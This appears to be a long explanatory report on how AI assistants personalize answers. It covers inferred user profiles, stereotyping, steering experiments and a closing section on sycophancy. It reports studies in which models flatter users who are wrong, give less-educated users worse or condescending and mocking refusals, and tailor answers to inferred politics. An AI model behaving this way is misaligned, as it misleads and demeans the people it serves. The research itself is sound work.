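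The test on real conversations covered only gender and only one small Llama model, because the questions could influence the answers. For example, when the researchers asked the model to write a story about the user, the main character was almost always female. Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, have since trained similar tools to predict a model's behaviour from its internal activity.

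Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, let the model supply its own training labels. They show it a real conversation, ask multiple-choice questions about the user and record the probability it gives each option. They also take its internal activity at one layer, a long list of numbers **h**, and compress it into a list of 128 numbers:

**v** = **Ah**.

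A second copy of the model gets the same questions without the conversation. The researchers add **Bv** to that copy's internal activity and adjust **A** and **B** until its answers match the first copy's as closely as possible. Since the second copy never sees the conversation, **v** has to contain whatever the first copy inferred about the user. Researchers can read **v** to identify these inferences, or change it and see whether the answers change.

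The experiment used three models with seven or eight billion parameters. In the Llama model, editing **v** changed the targeted belief in 78% of cases, while a similar edit to the uncompressed activity changed it in 21%. But the edits also changed the model's other beliefs about the user 37% of the time. Someone using a dashboard to correct the model's guess about their education could therefore unknowingly change its guess about their income.

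The same study raises doubts about tests on artificial conversations. Holmov and colleagues trained probes on prompts that contained explicit clues about the user. On a scale where 1 is perfect, these probes scored 0.98 or 0.99 on similar prompts, but only 0.39 to 0.43 on natural conversations. The dashboard's probes were right at least 94% of the time on generated conversations, but they may also be less accurate in ordinary use.

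Both methods recover what a model assumes about a user, which may be false. A decoder showing that a model represented Ruth as intuitive might explain why the model left out the figures, but it would not be evidence that she is intuitive. Knowing the assumption could still be valuable. Holmov and colleagues found that a model's assumption about a user's intentions can affect whether it refuses a request, so a wrong guess can harm someone more than a badly chosen format would.

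### What ChatGPT stored about its users

Stored memories are easier to inspect. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied 80 regular ChatGPT users who obtained their data under the GDPR and donated it. The sample contained 2,050 memory entries from 65 of these users.

The system created 96% of the entries without a detected request from the user. The researchers searched the messages that triggered the entries for terms such as "remember" and "add to memory", and found a request in 84 cases. The terms they list are English, while most participants lived in continental Europe, so the search may have missed a few requests. A larger study, *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026), supports the result, with 4.64% of 7,051 memory updates following a direct command.

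About 52% of the entries had psychological content, but 73% of those recorded preferences, wishes or goals rather than how the user thinks. Only 14% recorded emotions. One entry noted a fear of failure, especially over big career decisions, and another recorded that the user had not known what a Gantt chart was. An assistant could use much of this to adapt to what people know and want, without assigning anyone a cognitive style.

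The study's figure of 84% for entries "grounded" in what users said is the average share of an entry's words that also appear in the user's history. That history included earlier memories, so an old mistake could make a new one look well supported. The overlap was 47% when entries were compared with only the messages that triggered them. Shared words also don't guarantee the same meaning. "Ruth wants a variable loan" and "Ruth doesn't want a variable loan" are nearly identical by this measure.

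Dash and colleagues therefore also had GPT-4o judge whether each entry followed from the history. It rated 77% as directly stated or paraphrased, 14% as logically inferred, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported. Some of the unsupported entries may have come from uploaded files that GPT-4o didn't have access to. One weakly supported entry was that a user liked Nirvana, based on their request for similar bands. The user probably does like Nirvana, but they could have been choosing music for a friend.

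Garimella examined 12,112 ChatGPT memories from 766 people in *What does ChatGPT remember about you?* and found most of them mundane. But in the study by Dash and colleagues, 35% of participants had health information in their memories, although OpenAI says it trains ChatGPT not to store such details unless the user asks. GPT-4o labelled the memories, and in a sample it agreed with the researchers on personal data only 74% of the time, so the exact figure is uncertain.

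OpenAI has since changed how ChatGPT's memory works. On June 4, 2026, it updated a background process called dreaming, which combines information from many conversations (Reece, 2026). ChatGPT now writes a prose profile with categories such as work, hobbies and travel instead of a list of separate facts, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you*. OpenAI says the new process makes it easier for ChatGPT to remember things that come up naturally, without being asked to. The percentages from the older entries may therefore not describe the current system.

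In OpenAI's own tests, ChatGPT's score for recalling facts rose from 67.9% in 2025 to 82.8%, and its score for keeping information up to date rose from 52.2% to 75.1%. Better recall would help an assistant remember that Ruth plans to sell her house in four years, but it doesn't show that the assistant's conclusions about her character are right. A profile drawn from many conversations is also harder to check than a note that came from one message.

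### Why a profile can seem accurate when it isn't

People can reliably say whether a profile gets facts such as their job right, but their agreement is weaker evidence that it describes their personality accurately, because they readily accept vague descriptions of themselves. Psychologists call this the Barnum effect.

For *The Fallacy of Personal Validation* (1949), Bertram Forer gave 39 psychology students a personality test and, a week later, handed each of them what looked like an individual report. All the reports were identical, and Forer had taken most of the text from an astrology book. The students rated its accuracy at about 4.3 out of 5 on average.

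The statements worked because they were true of nearly everyone and often covered both possibilities. An assistant could tell both Ruth and Colin that they like to understand the reasons for a decision but sometimes trust their instincts, and each might feel that it knew them well. If a statement fits 90% of people, someone's agreement with it is weak evidence that the assistant has understood them in particular. People accept flattering statements even more readily, which matters because models tend to rate people generously.

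The guided chats show why users' agreement with a profile is weak evidence that it is accurate. Matšenas and colleagues asked participants to rate the accuracy of their scores from the chats and from the inventory. The ratings for both averaged about 4 out of 5 for each trait, with no significant difference. Yet the two sets of scores agreed only moderately, and their averages differed significantly for agreeableness and extraversion. Either participants could not reliably tell which scores were more accurate, or they regarded a fairly wide range of scores as a good description of themselves. Because they were rating scores on named traits rather than Forer's vague sentences, the Barnum effect may explain only part of this result.

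A profile can also change how people see themselves. In Moser and Zumbach's study, students did better with material that matched a learning style they had only been told they had. If ChatGPT repeatedly described Ruth as an intuitive thinker, she might come to agree, and her agreement would seem to confirm the description.

A better check is to show people someone else's profile as well as their own. If a user rates her own profile 4.3 and a stranger's 4.2, her rating is little evidence that the profile describes her in particular. Researchers could also ask many users to pick their own profile from a pair without names. If the profiles contained nothing specific to the person, users would choose correctly about half the time.

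## Whether tailoring stereotypes users and narrows what they are shown

If Ruth can't tell her own profile from a stranger's, the profile probably describes a kind of person rather than Ruth. Stereotyping starts similarly. An assistant with only a few cues about someone assumes the traits that usually go with those cues, and may then treat its assumptions as facts about that person.

### How a guess about one person comes to rest on a group

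Language models contain a good deal of information about groups. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) tested Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 on opinion surveys in which some groups' answers differed from the national figure. The models got the direction of the difference right about 79% to 83% of the time, with an answer of "no difference" counted as half right.

This kind of knowledge is much less informative about any one person. Suppose half of all borrowers want to see figures, but only 40% of those who write long, worried messages do. The best guess about Ruth is then that she doesn't want figures. An assistant that always acts on its best guess will leave them out for everyone who writes as she does, including the 40% who want them, even though the difference between the groups is modest.

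Evidence from Ruth can outweigh evidence about her group. Suppose she asks what she would pay each month, and people who want figures are five times as likely to ask this as people who don't. The odds that she wants figures rise from 40:60 to 200:60, a probability of about 77%. An assistant that keeps its first guess after she asks this is stereotyping her.

### Stereotyped cues in a conversation

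In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek and colleagues measured how strongly such cues affect Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B. Over six rounds, simulated users asked for advice about food, drinks, hobbies and jokes that friends made about them. The items in a conversation were either all stereotypical of one group, such as miso soup for Asian people or beer for men, or neutral, such as bread or water.

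A probe of Gemma's internal activity classified 7.4% of these users as Asian after neutral conversations and 98.8% after conversations full of stereotypically Asian items, although none of them had said anything about who they were. For Llama, the share rose from zero to 24.6%.

Asking the models directly would not have revealed this assumption, because they named the stereotyped group no more than 2% of the time when users asked questions such as "What is my race?" It appeared indirectly, for example when Llama wrote a story about a user attending a festival "from my culture" and filled it with Korean street food and K-pop.

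Stating their identity at the start gave users some protection against being stereotyped, but did not always prevent it. In Gemma, when white users then discussed interests stereotypical of another race, the probe assigned them to that race more often than to their own. In Llama, when users discussed stereotyped topics, the probe assigned them the wrong gender up to 38.6% of the time.

The correction that worked for users who had stated an identity generally failed for those who hadn't. When the researchers pushed the models' internal activity towards "no information", the models mentioned the stereotyped group even more often in their indirect answers. A control that lets Ruth tell the assistant who she is may therefore be easier to build than one that stops it from guessing.

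### Locating the signal and removing it

Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, looked for the internal signal that connects demographic cues to changed answers. They had GPT-4o write 50 pairs of conversations for each of nine race, gender and age groups. The conversations in each pair covered the same topics and ended with a request for five films, but only one included cues associated with the group. They ran the pairs on five models with between 7 and 14 billion parameters.

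They measured how much the cues had changed the model's internal activity by the end of the request:

s = ‖**A**(cued) − **A**(neutral)‖ / ‖**A**(request alone)‖,

where each **A** is a list of numbers and the bars give its overall size. In the strongest case, Llama with cues associated with Asian people, s correlated at 0.87 with how far the recommendations shifted. Many of the other correlations were much weaker, especially when the recommendations hardly changed. Cues associated with Black people and with children significantly changed the recommendations in all five models, while cues associated with white people did so in none.

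The researchers then tried to remove the signal. They averaged the change across conversations to get a direction **v** of length 1, and adjusted the model's activity **h** while it wrote:

**h′** = **h** − α(**h** · **v**)**v**.

Setting α to 1 removes the part of **h** that lies along **v**. In Qwen3-8B, setting α to 5 reduced the share of films associated with the user's apparent race by 12.8 percentage points in conversations that also contained age cues, and by 9.2 points in those that also contained gender cues. Each drop is roughly half a film in a list of five. Adjusting a random direction by the same amount changed the share by 0.1 points.

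However, an α of 5 reverses the signal and makes it four times as large, rather than just deleting it. The result is therefore good evidence that the direction affects recommendations, but weaker evidence that deleting it would be enough. Telling the models to ignore demographics had less effect than the adjustment in most cases, and it sometimes moved Mistral's recommendations the wrong way.

It was also hard to remove one assumption without disturbing others. In 18 tests on conversations with two kinds of cue, the adjustment significantly reduced the films it targeted in seven. Films associated with the other cue stayed unchanged in only three of those seven. The experiment also cannot fully separate stereotyping from following the conversation, as Yan and colleagues acknowledge. Someone who mentions a Kwanzaa celebration might get films about Black history because the model has inferred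 their race, or because Kwanzaa came up.

### Weaker effects in real conversations

The conversations in both experiments were full of cues. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) instead used real conversations from two collections in which people had reported their age, gender and other characteristics. The researchers added questions about salary, benefits, medical care, law and politics to the end of each conversation and compared the answers from three open models.

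Differences between groups were often statistically significant but tiny. Where differences in recommended salary were statistically significant, the gap between the furthest-apart groups averaged $360. The furthest-apart groups got different answers to at most 2.5 of 50 yes-or-no questions. But recommended salaries could differ by as much as $20,000 between individual conversations.

The topic of the conversation explained much more than the user's group did. The table shows the average difference between the salaries Gemma 3 recommended to two users.

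| | Same topic | Different topics |
|---|---|---|
| Same group | $1,494 | $1,678 |
| Different groups | $1,508 | $1,681 |

Changing the topic added about $180, while changing the group added $3 to $14. Models recommended higher salaries after conversations about luxury travel and lower ones after conversations about job searches or tight budgets.

A stronger model, Kimi K2.6, also struggled to guess users' characteristics, and for five of the seven tested it did no better than always naming the most common group. This makes it unlikely that hidden guesses about identity caused most of the differences. But the topics users discuss can produce unequal treatment without such guesses. Younger people talked more about looking for work, so they received slightly lower salary recommendations on average. An auditor who checked only whether the model had inferred their age would miss this difference.

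The kind of cue that signals a user's group also affects the answers. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) signalled race and gender through names, dialect, earlier conversations and explicit statements, in 14.8 million prompts to GPT-5.2 and two small open models. They recorded how each cue changed the answers compared with no cue. The changes for Black and white users correlated at about 0.98 when the kind of cue was the same, but changes for the same group correlated at only about 0.66 across different kinds of cue. The models were apparently responding more to the form of the cue than to the group it indicated. In legal advice from GPT-5.2, some cues favoured Black users while others favoured white users. An auditor who tests only names could therefore miss that an assistant treats dialect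 speakers differently.

In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI replayed ChatGPT requests with different names attached and had a language model compare the replies. The language model detected harmful gender stereotypes in fewer than 0.1% of pairs, and quality did not differ significantly by gender or race. The stereotype rate was higher for story requests, exceeding 2% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest model reported for that task.

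Across several models and tasks, bias was 3 to 12 times smaller after reinforcement learning, the stage in which developers reward a model for better answers. Before this stage, GPT-4o mini responded to the request "What is 44:4" by telling a user named Melissa about infants and a user named Anthony about chromosomes. Afterwards it told both of them that 44 divided by 4 is 11. But the test varied only the user's name, not the topics and writing styles that also differ among real users.

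### Worse answers for people who seem less educated

A user can ignore a stereotyped film list but may not realize that an answer is wrong. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) put short biographies before 1,000 multiple-choice science questions and 817 about common misconceptions, then checked whether the models still answered correctly. One comparison used pairs of biographies with the same hobbies and very similar wording but different levels of education. The table shows the percentage of science questions each model got right.

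| Model | No biography | US, more educated | US, less educated | Iran, more educated | Iran, less educated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 96.2 | 95.4 | 96.2 | 96.0 | 95.4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 95.6 | 94.1 | 91.7 | 94.8 | 69.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 88.7 | 67.4 | 74.3 | 77.0 | 66.0 |

GPT-4's score hardly changed, while Claude did far worse for the less educated Iranian. Llama did worse with every biography, and its score was lower for the educated American than for the less educated one. The extra text may have confused it regardless of its content. In the main experiment, however, all three models did significantly worse on the misconceptions test with biographies of less educated users than with no biography.

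Claude also refused 10.9% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6% when it was given no biography. It declined to tell a Russian villager which bombs release an unusually large share of their energy as heat, and suggested talking about fishing or folk music instead. It answered "nuclear" when the question came without a biography. The researchers read the refusals and found condescending or mocking language in 44% of Claude's responses to less educated users, including imitations of broken English.

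The biographies were caricatures. One described a Texan who "didn't get much schoolin'" and liked whittling. Poole-Dayan and colleagues accept that the caricatures may have exaggerated the results, and few people describe themselves before asking a science question. But an assistant's memory could supply a similar description without the user typing it.

Newer models do much better on at least one related task. Xia (2026), in *Patient Register Does Not Alter Clinical AI Diagnosis*, took 400 real hospital cases and rewrote each patient's account in six styles, including anxious, less educated, dialectal and medically precise, without changing the facts. In Chinese, Claude Fable 5.2 was right between 97.5% and 98.2% of the time depending on the wording, and GPT-6.2 Astra between 97.9% and 99.1%. Accuracy varied by less than three percentage points for all five leading models, and the English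 results were similar.

This is reassuring about Ruth's anxious paragraphs, but the test was easier than a conversation. Each model received all the important facts at once, whereas a real patient with little education might leave some out. Xia notes that Omar and colleagues (2026) did find that communication style had effects in conversations, where a patient's wording can change the system's next question.

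Some inequality also remains in ordinary writing tasks. For *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) translated real Chinese requests into English at different levels of fluency and gave 5,000 versions to 34 open-weight models. The models didn't copy spelling mistakes into their answers, but they tended to mirror weak organization and limited vocabulary. Answers scored 0.04 to 0.14 points higher on a five-point scale for each one-point rise in an aspect of fluency, measured on a four-point scale, compared with about 0.21 points higher for a tenfold increase in model size.

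This can happen without the model inferring anything about the user. A poorly developed request gives the model less information. Someone who asks for help with a job application because their English is weak also doesn't want it written in weak English, even though matching their vocabulary may look like good tailoring. The size of the gap is uncertain because the scores came from another language model, which agreed only moderately with human raters (a correlation of 0.55).

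Models also have less information about some people's lives. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study in which models correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday culture in the US but only 12% of those about Ethiopia. Inferring more about an Ethiopian user wouldn't fix that, because the models lack information about Ethiopia.

### Whether judging by type wrongs the person

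Even if the assistant's guess about Ruth is reasonable and does her no measurable harm, she might object that it treated her as a type instead of an individual.

But nearly every judgement about a stranger relies on evidence about other people. A pharmacist warns a new customer about a side effect because other patients have had it. Likewise, an assistant generalizes from other borrowers when it tells Ruth that a sudden rise in payments could strain her budget. If treating people as individuals meant never generalizing from others, nobody could advise someone they had just met.

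The legal philosopher Benjamin Eidelson offers a more workable account in *Treating People as Individuals* (2013). He argues that treating people as individuals means respecting their autonomy, which is compatible with generalizing about them. On his account, anyone judging a person must give reasonable weight to available evidence of how that person has shaped their own life, and must not treat them as incapable of choosing differently from what the statistics suggest. In *Respect, Individualism, and Colorblindness*, he describes this as taking "due account" of what a person's self-defining choices convey. He also argues there that inferences from race need not be disrespectful, and that respect can sometimes require them.

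On this account, the assistant may start from a generalization about anxious borrowers. It goes wrong if it leaves out the figures even after Ruth says she wants to understand the worst case, or if it assumes that someone like her could never work through a table. The same reasoning counts against suggesting recipes based on a user's clothes, as in OpenAI's example.

Rima Basu, another philosopher, goes further in *The Wrongs of Racist Beliefs* (2019), arguing that a belief can wrong the person it is about even if the believer never acts on it. In one of her examples, a waiter assumes that a Black diner will leave a small tip because statistics suggest that Black diners tip less on average. The diner could reasonably feel wronged even if the assumption turned out to be true.

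Critics reply that people can't just decide to ignore evidence, and that a belief that fits the evidence is hard to fault as a belief. One answer is that someone who risks wronging another person should demand more evidence before making up their mind, so the waiter can know the statistic and still form no view about this diner.

It isn't clear that a language model has beliefs in the relevant sense. If it doesn't, a pattern in its internal activity can't wrong Ruth in the way Basu describes. But the company still chooses whether to store a sentence calling her an intuitive thinker and use it in later answers, and Eidelson's account applies to that choice whether or not the model believes anything.

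### Whether "analytic thinker" is different from a demographic label

Labeling a user's cognitive style seems less objectionable than labeling their race. People haven't been enslaved or denied the vote for being intuitive thinkers, so a wrong label doesn't add to a long history of mistreatment. The label is also supposed to describe how a person thinks, which is at least more relevant than race when explaining a mortgage to them.

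Labels for cognitive style can reflect demographic stereotypes. People often stereotype men as analytical and women as emotional or intuitive. An assistant that calls Colin analytical and Ruth intuitive might be responding partly to their names, not just their messages. A simple test would be to swap the names and keep the messages the same. If the assistant rated Ruth's messages as more analytical when they were signed "Colin", its label would be based partly on an assumption about gender.

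A cognitive label is also harder to contest than a demographic one, partly because Ruth can't disprove it. The people an assistant has labelled intuitive will probably never find one another either, so they are unlikely to notice a pattern of bad treatment and organize against it, as demographic groups can.

Labelling a user can change the substance of an answer as well as its format. The closest evidence concerns autism, which is a diagnosis rather than a cognitive style but comes with many assumptions about how people think. In *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?*, Wohn, Çarık and colleagues (2026) collected 345,000 responses from six models, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, to dilemmas with two options, such as whether to join colleagues for drinks or go home and rest. The models gave advice with and without being told that the user was autistic.

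To check that each dilemma captured a stereotype, the researchers first had the user state the stereotyped trait outright, such as poor social skills. They then tested whether mentioning autism shifted the advice in the same way. For four stereotypes, it did in most of the models, which more often told autistic users to avoid social events, confrontations, new experiences and romantic relationships.

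Among eleven autistic people who discussed the results, some found the advice affirming, perhaps because it gave them permission to skip things they found exhausting. Others found it infantilizing and worried that it would discourage vulnerable people from meeting their social needs. Both reactions make sense, since the same advice can respect one person's limits and underestimate what another can do. A diagnosis alone doesn't show which is true of a particular user, though an assistant could ask what happened the last time they went for drinks.

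These users disclosed their autism, so the problem can arise even when an assistant infers nothing in secret. Telling an assistant that you are an analytical thinker could have a similar effect.

### What happened to the filter bubble

Tailoring can also narrow what people see. Eli Pariser, an American activist, popularized this worry in *The Filter Bubble* (2011). He described two friends who searched Google for "BP" during the 2010 oil spill. One got news about the spill, and the other information about investing in BP. Pariser argued that personalization would surround people with content they already liked, without showing them what it had left out.

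Later studies mostly found smaller effects than this suggests. Hannák and colleagues (2013) compared Google results for different users and attributed differences in about 12% of results to personalization. Bakshy, Messing and Adamic (2015), who worked at Facebook, studied 10.1 million of its American users. The ranking algorithm reduced the amount of politically opposing news people saw by 5% to 8%, and their own choices of friends and links mattered more overall.

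A narrower feed may not change what people think. Nyhan and colleagues (2023) cut the content Facebook users saw from politically like-minded sources by about a third for three months around the 2020 US election. This had no detectable effect on eight measures of political attitudes, including polarization. Three months may be too short to undo years of exposure, and Facebook is only one source of news, but the result counts against the stronger versions of the theory that narrow feeds polarize people.

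An assistant could still narrow what users see more than a feed does. A search engine shows several results, so a user who dislikes the first can try the next, but an assistant often gives a single answer with no sign of what it left out. One example is the dashboard model's answer that there were no direct flights to Hawaii. But a user can also ask an assistant for the strongest opposing argument and get it within seconds, which no feed makes as easy.

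### ChatGPT's answers by inferred politics

Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025), in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, tested whether ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, changed its answers with a user's apparent politics. They created one user with typically Republican views on guns, abortion, vaccination and diversity programmes, one with typically Democratic views, and one who had expressed no views. They conveyed the views without naming a party, either through custom instructions or by chatting until ChatGPT saved them to memory. Then they asked eight questions about other subjects in new chats.

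Some answers differed in substance. When asked for three ways to improve America, ChatGPT told the Republican with custom instructions to secure the border and make government more accountable, and told the Democrat to reform elections and invest in clean energy. When the Republican asked how to improve the world, its suggestions included church programmes and defending national sovereignty. But ChatGPT gave all the users much the same account of climate change, and the news stories it selected had no clear connection to their politics.

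The researchers also measured word overlap by dividing the number of distinct words that appeared in both answers by the number that appeared in either. Two answers with 100 distinct words each and 40 in common would have an overlap of 40/160, or 0.25.

| Answers compared | Average overlap |
|---|---|
| Democrat (instructions) and no stated views | 0.32 |
| Republican (instructions) and no stated views | 0.26 |
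| Democrat and Republican (both instructions) | 0.24 |
| Democrat and Republican (both memory) | 0.24 |
| Democrat (instructions) and Democrat (memory) | 0.30 |
| Republican (instructions) and Republican (memory) | 0.23 |

Karadal and Keküllüoğlu connect the first two rows to other research suggesting that ChatGPT leans left. But in the last row, the Republican's two sets of answers overlapped no more than a Republican's and a Democrat's did, so we can't tell from these numbers whether the differences come from politics or from ordinary variation between replies. The differences in what ChatGPT recommended are more convincing, though they come from a handful of answers by a model that OpenAI has since replaced.

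Users had also deliberately supplied the views in the custom instructions, and a conservative might reasonably want conservative proposals. But an opinion on gun control isn't a request for tailored answers on everything else, and someone who wanted to know the main proposals in American politics would have got only some of them. Whether an assistant also starts agreeing with its user's views is a separate question.

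People can narrow their own information even without tailoring. For their 2024 paper *Generative Echo Chamber?*, Sharma, Liao and Xiao had people research controversial topics using either ordinary web search or a conversational system built on a language model. Those using the conversational system asked more one-sided questions. A second experiment found that a chatbot that favoured the user's existing opinion made this worse. The chatbots are now dated, but the design separates two possible causes of narrowing, the questions people ask and the slant of the answers they get.

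### Growing into the label

A label could also become more accurate because the person changes. People can learn how others have classified them and behave differently as a result, which may then lead experts to revise the category. The philosopher Ian Hacking called this a looping effect.

Hacking's best-known example is multiple personality. As the diagnosis spread in the 1970s and 1980s, therapists and patients learned what to expect from it. Patients began to report more personalities, and clinicians' descriptions of the condition changed in turn. Hacking thought the patients were in real distress rather than pretending, and that the category gave them a way to understand and express it.

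An assistant could start a similar loop. If Ruth avoided tables because the assistant had called her an intuitive thinker, she would get less practice with them and might come to find them harder than other people do. Moser and Zumbach's students acted on a false label, but nobody showed that the label had a lasting effect on them.

Nobody appears to have shown that labelling users changes how they later solve problems without the AI assistant. Researchers could test this by giving people labels at random, having them use an assistant for several months, and then watching how they tackle a problem without it. A comparison group would get the same tailored answers without being told the label, since months of reading only prose might make anyone slower with tables.

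A label can also seem to gain support even though the person hasn't changed. If the assistant never shows Ruth a table, all her satisfied replies will follow prose, and the system may count each one as further evidence that she prefers it. Designers can guard against this by occasionally offering a different format and by not treating a lack of complaints as evidence of a preference.

### The sameness of default answers

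Refusing to tailor can also narrow what users are shown, because a single default can make everyone's answers alike. Doshi and Hauser (2024) gave some writers story ideas from GPT-4. Readers rated their stories as more creative on average than those written without help, but the stories were also more similar to one another. The same could happen on a much larger scale if millions of people ask an assistant for a wedding speech or a business idea.

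Tailoring could counter this by using details specific to each person. A speech that draws on how the couple met will differ from other speeches, and the user can supply that story without the assistant having to guess how they think.

Tailoring by type adds much less variety. If an assistant sorted people into the sixteen Myers-Briggs types and wrote one answer for each, there would be sixteen answers instead of one, but an INTJ would keep getting the INTJ answer. Ruth would see a wider range if the assistant sometimes offered her two quite different suggestions, including one that people like her don't usually choose.

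## Whether tailoring makes assistants too agreeable

An assistant that shows Ruth a suggestion people like her don't usually choose also risks annoying her. It can win her approval more easily by telling her what she hopes to hear, and the more it knows about her, the better it can guess what that is. Tailoring could therefore increase sycophancy even if the designers only wanted to make answers easier to follow.

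### How a profile could lead to flattery

Developers train assistants partly on raters' approval, so if raters like agreement, assistants learn to agree. To agree with an opinion the user hasn't stated, an assistant has to guess it, and a profile of the user makes that guess more accurate.

Suppose an answer gains one point of approval if it leans towards the loan that the user privately favours, and loses one if it leans towards the other. If the model guesses the favourite correctly with probability p, leaning gains an average of

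p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

points compared with a balanced answer. With no information about the user, p is 0.5 and leaning gains nothing. If a profile describes Ruth as anxious about debt and raises p to 0.8, leaning gains 0.6 points. Nothing about the loans has changed, but a slanted answer now earns more approval than a balanced one.

Raters seem to reward agreement slightly. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examines three collections of human judgements that developers can use for training. In Anthropic's collection, the preferred answer was more agreeable than the alternative in 35.5% of comparisons and less agreeable in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 percentage points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where the public votes on models' answers, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which gathered ratings from five countries.

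Much of this preference was reasonable, because users are often right. But Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points even when the user was wrong about a moral or personal matter. Raters in Community Alignment slightly favoured the less agreeable answer in these cases. Training on approval may therefore produce more flattery with some raters than with others. The researchers didn't train a model on these judgements, so they can't say how much would result.

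### False claims, outlooks and poor work

If Ruth says that a rate cap freezes her payment, an assistant that agrees is endorsing a false claim, because the cap only limits how far the rate can rise. If she thinks all debt is shameful, the assistant might adopt her outlook and call the larger of two loans reckless, without stating anything false. If she shares a household budget that leaves out insurance and repairs, the assistant might praise it as thorough.

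Ruth can check the false claim against her loan contract. She would find it harder to notice that the assistant had adopted her outlook, because every sentence might be accurate and the slant would seem like common sense to her. If the assistant praised the budget, she wouldn't get the criticism she needed, and she probably wouldn't realize it was missing.

### Two weeks of real conversations

*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested how models respond when they have information about a real person. In the study, 38 American college students used a chatbot for two weeks, asking whatever they normally would, and averaged 90 queries each.

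The researchers then gave five models ten personal dilemmas, each ending with a question such as whether the person had been wrong. They had adapted the dilemmas from posts on a Reddit forum, and the forum's members had judged each poster to be at fault. A reply counted as sycophantic only if it gave no hint that the person had done anything wrong. GPT-4o classified the replies, and its labels matched the majority view of three human annotators 81.5% of the time.

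Each model answered with no context, with a student's full conversations, and with a short memory profile based on those conversations. The table shows how often replies were sycophantic without context and how many percentage points each kind of context added to that rate.

| Model | No context | Full conversations | Memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
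| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | No significant change |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

A model can receive a user's profile without becoming noticeably more agreeable, as GPT-5.1 did. Llama's result for full conversations is less certain because the model produced gibberish with 38% of them, and the researchers excluded those cases.

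Surprisingly, a short profile had a larger effect on three models than the conversations it came from. One possible reason is that the profile came with an instruction to personalize, which Jain and colleagues suggest may matter more than the information about the user. Two other results fit this explanation. Adding unrelated conversations that contained nothing about the student raised the rate by 9 points for Gemini and 15 for Llama. And in the two models the researchers could check, a better understanding of the student's personality was not associated with more sycophancy.

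Models did reflect a student's outlook more closely when they understood the student's politics. The students rated, on a four-point scale, how closely explanations of ten political topics reflected their own views. Access to the conversations made no significant difference by itself. But when a student said the model had understood their politics very accurately, its explanations scored about 0.4 points higher for Claude Sonnet 4, and 0.24 for GPT-4.1 Mini, than when it had inferred nothing. A model may therefore need to know Ruth's views to adopt them, even though it can excuse her behaviour without knowing much about her.

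### The right profile and someone else's

A user profile might make a model more agreeable because of what it contains or simply because it is there. To separate these effects, Bhattacharjee and colleagues wrote 3,298 messages, each designed to tempt a model into agreeing with a particular fictional person. The messages covered facts, moral disputes, the person's view of themselves, their work and the nature of AI. Fourteen models answered each message under three conditions: with no description of the user, with a one-paragraph description of the right person, and with a description of someone very different in traits such as age, occupation and politics.

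The right description increased inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points. The wrong one changed it by 0.35 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.08 to 0.77, so it may have had no effect. The right description increased agreement in all 14 models, by amounts ranging from 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 for GPT-4o mini.

The content of a profile therefore matters, but the experiment doesn't show which part. The researchers had based each message on the right person's life, so the right profile was also the relevant one. Suppose Ruth claims that a variable loan is safe for her because nurses never lose their jobs. A profile confirming that she is a nurse makes her claim seem more plausible, while a profile of a retired farmer is irrelevant to it. To test whether a label for cognitive style has any effect, researchers would have to change only that label, from "intuitive"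 to "analytical".

Jain and colleagues never gave a model a stranger's profile, so an instruction to personalize could still matter, given these results. The instruction could make a model more likely to give answers that please the user, and a relevant profile could provide the information needed to do so.

The effect also depended on where the profile appeared. When a long series of unrelated maths, science and coding questions came between the right profile and the message, agreement was only 2.42 points higher than with no context. The user's attitude made a larger difference than the profile. Without any profile, models agreed inappropriately with 34.2% of messages from users who seemed closed to disagreement and 14.0% from users who seemed open to it. So even without a profile of Ruth, an assistant could be too agreeable with her because she sounds as if she has already decided.

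The fictional people had clearer and more consistent preferences than real users do, so the researchers think personalization probably has a smaller effect in ordinary use than they measured.

*Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) offers more direct evidence that a profile's content determines which way an answer leans. When the researchers reversed the preference stated in a profile, 94.8% of responses switched sides.

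Their study tested 13 models with a profile, with retrieved memories, with both and with neither. It measured three costs:

- irrelevant personal references, such as a user's job turning up in the answer to a sum
- fewer useful suggestions
- sycophancy.

To measure the second, the researchers collected about 20 suggestions for each request for advice, marked the ones that would be useful to a given person, and counted how many of those the model offered. GPT-5.4 included 87.4% of the useful suggestions without a user profile and 34.2% with one. The profile narrowed the advice within a single answer, much like a filter bubble, although some people would rather have three good suggestions than fifteen.

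Averaged across the models, personalization lowered scores by 45.9% for irrelevant references, 41.7% for useful suggestions and 61.7% for sycophancy. The sycophancy figure needs some caution because part of that test measured how far an answer moved from a general one towards the user's preferences, and personalization is meant to cause some of that movement. Wang and colleagues accept that behaviour they count as risky can be desirable in some settings.

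### What a memory system leaves out

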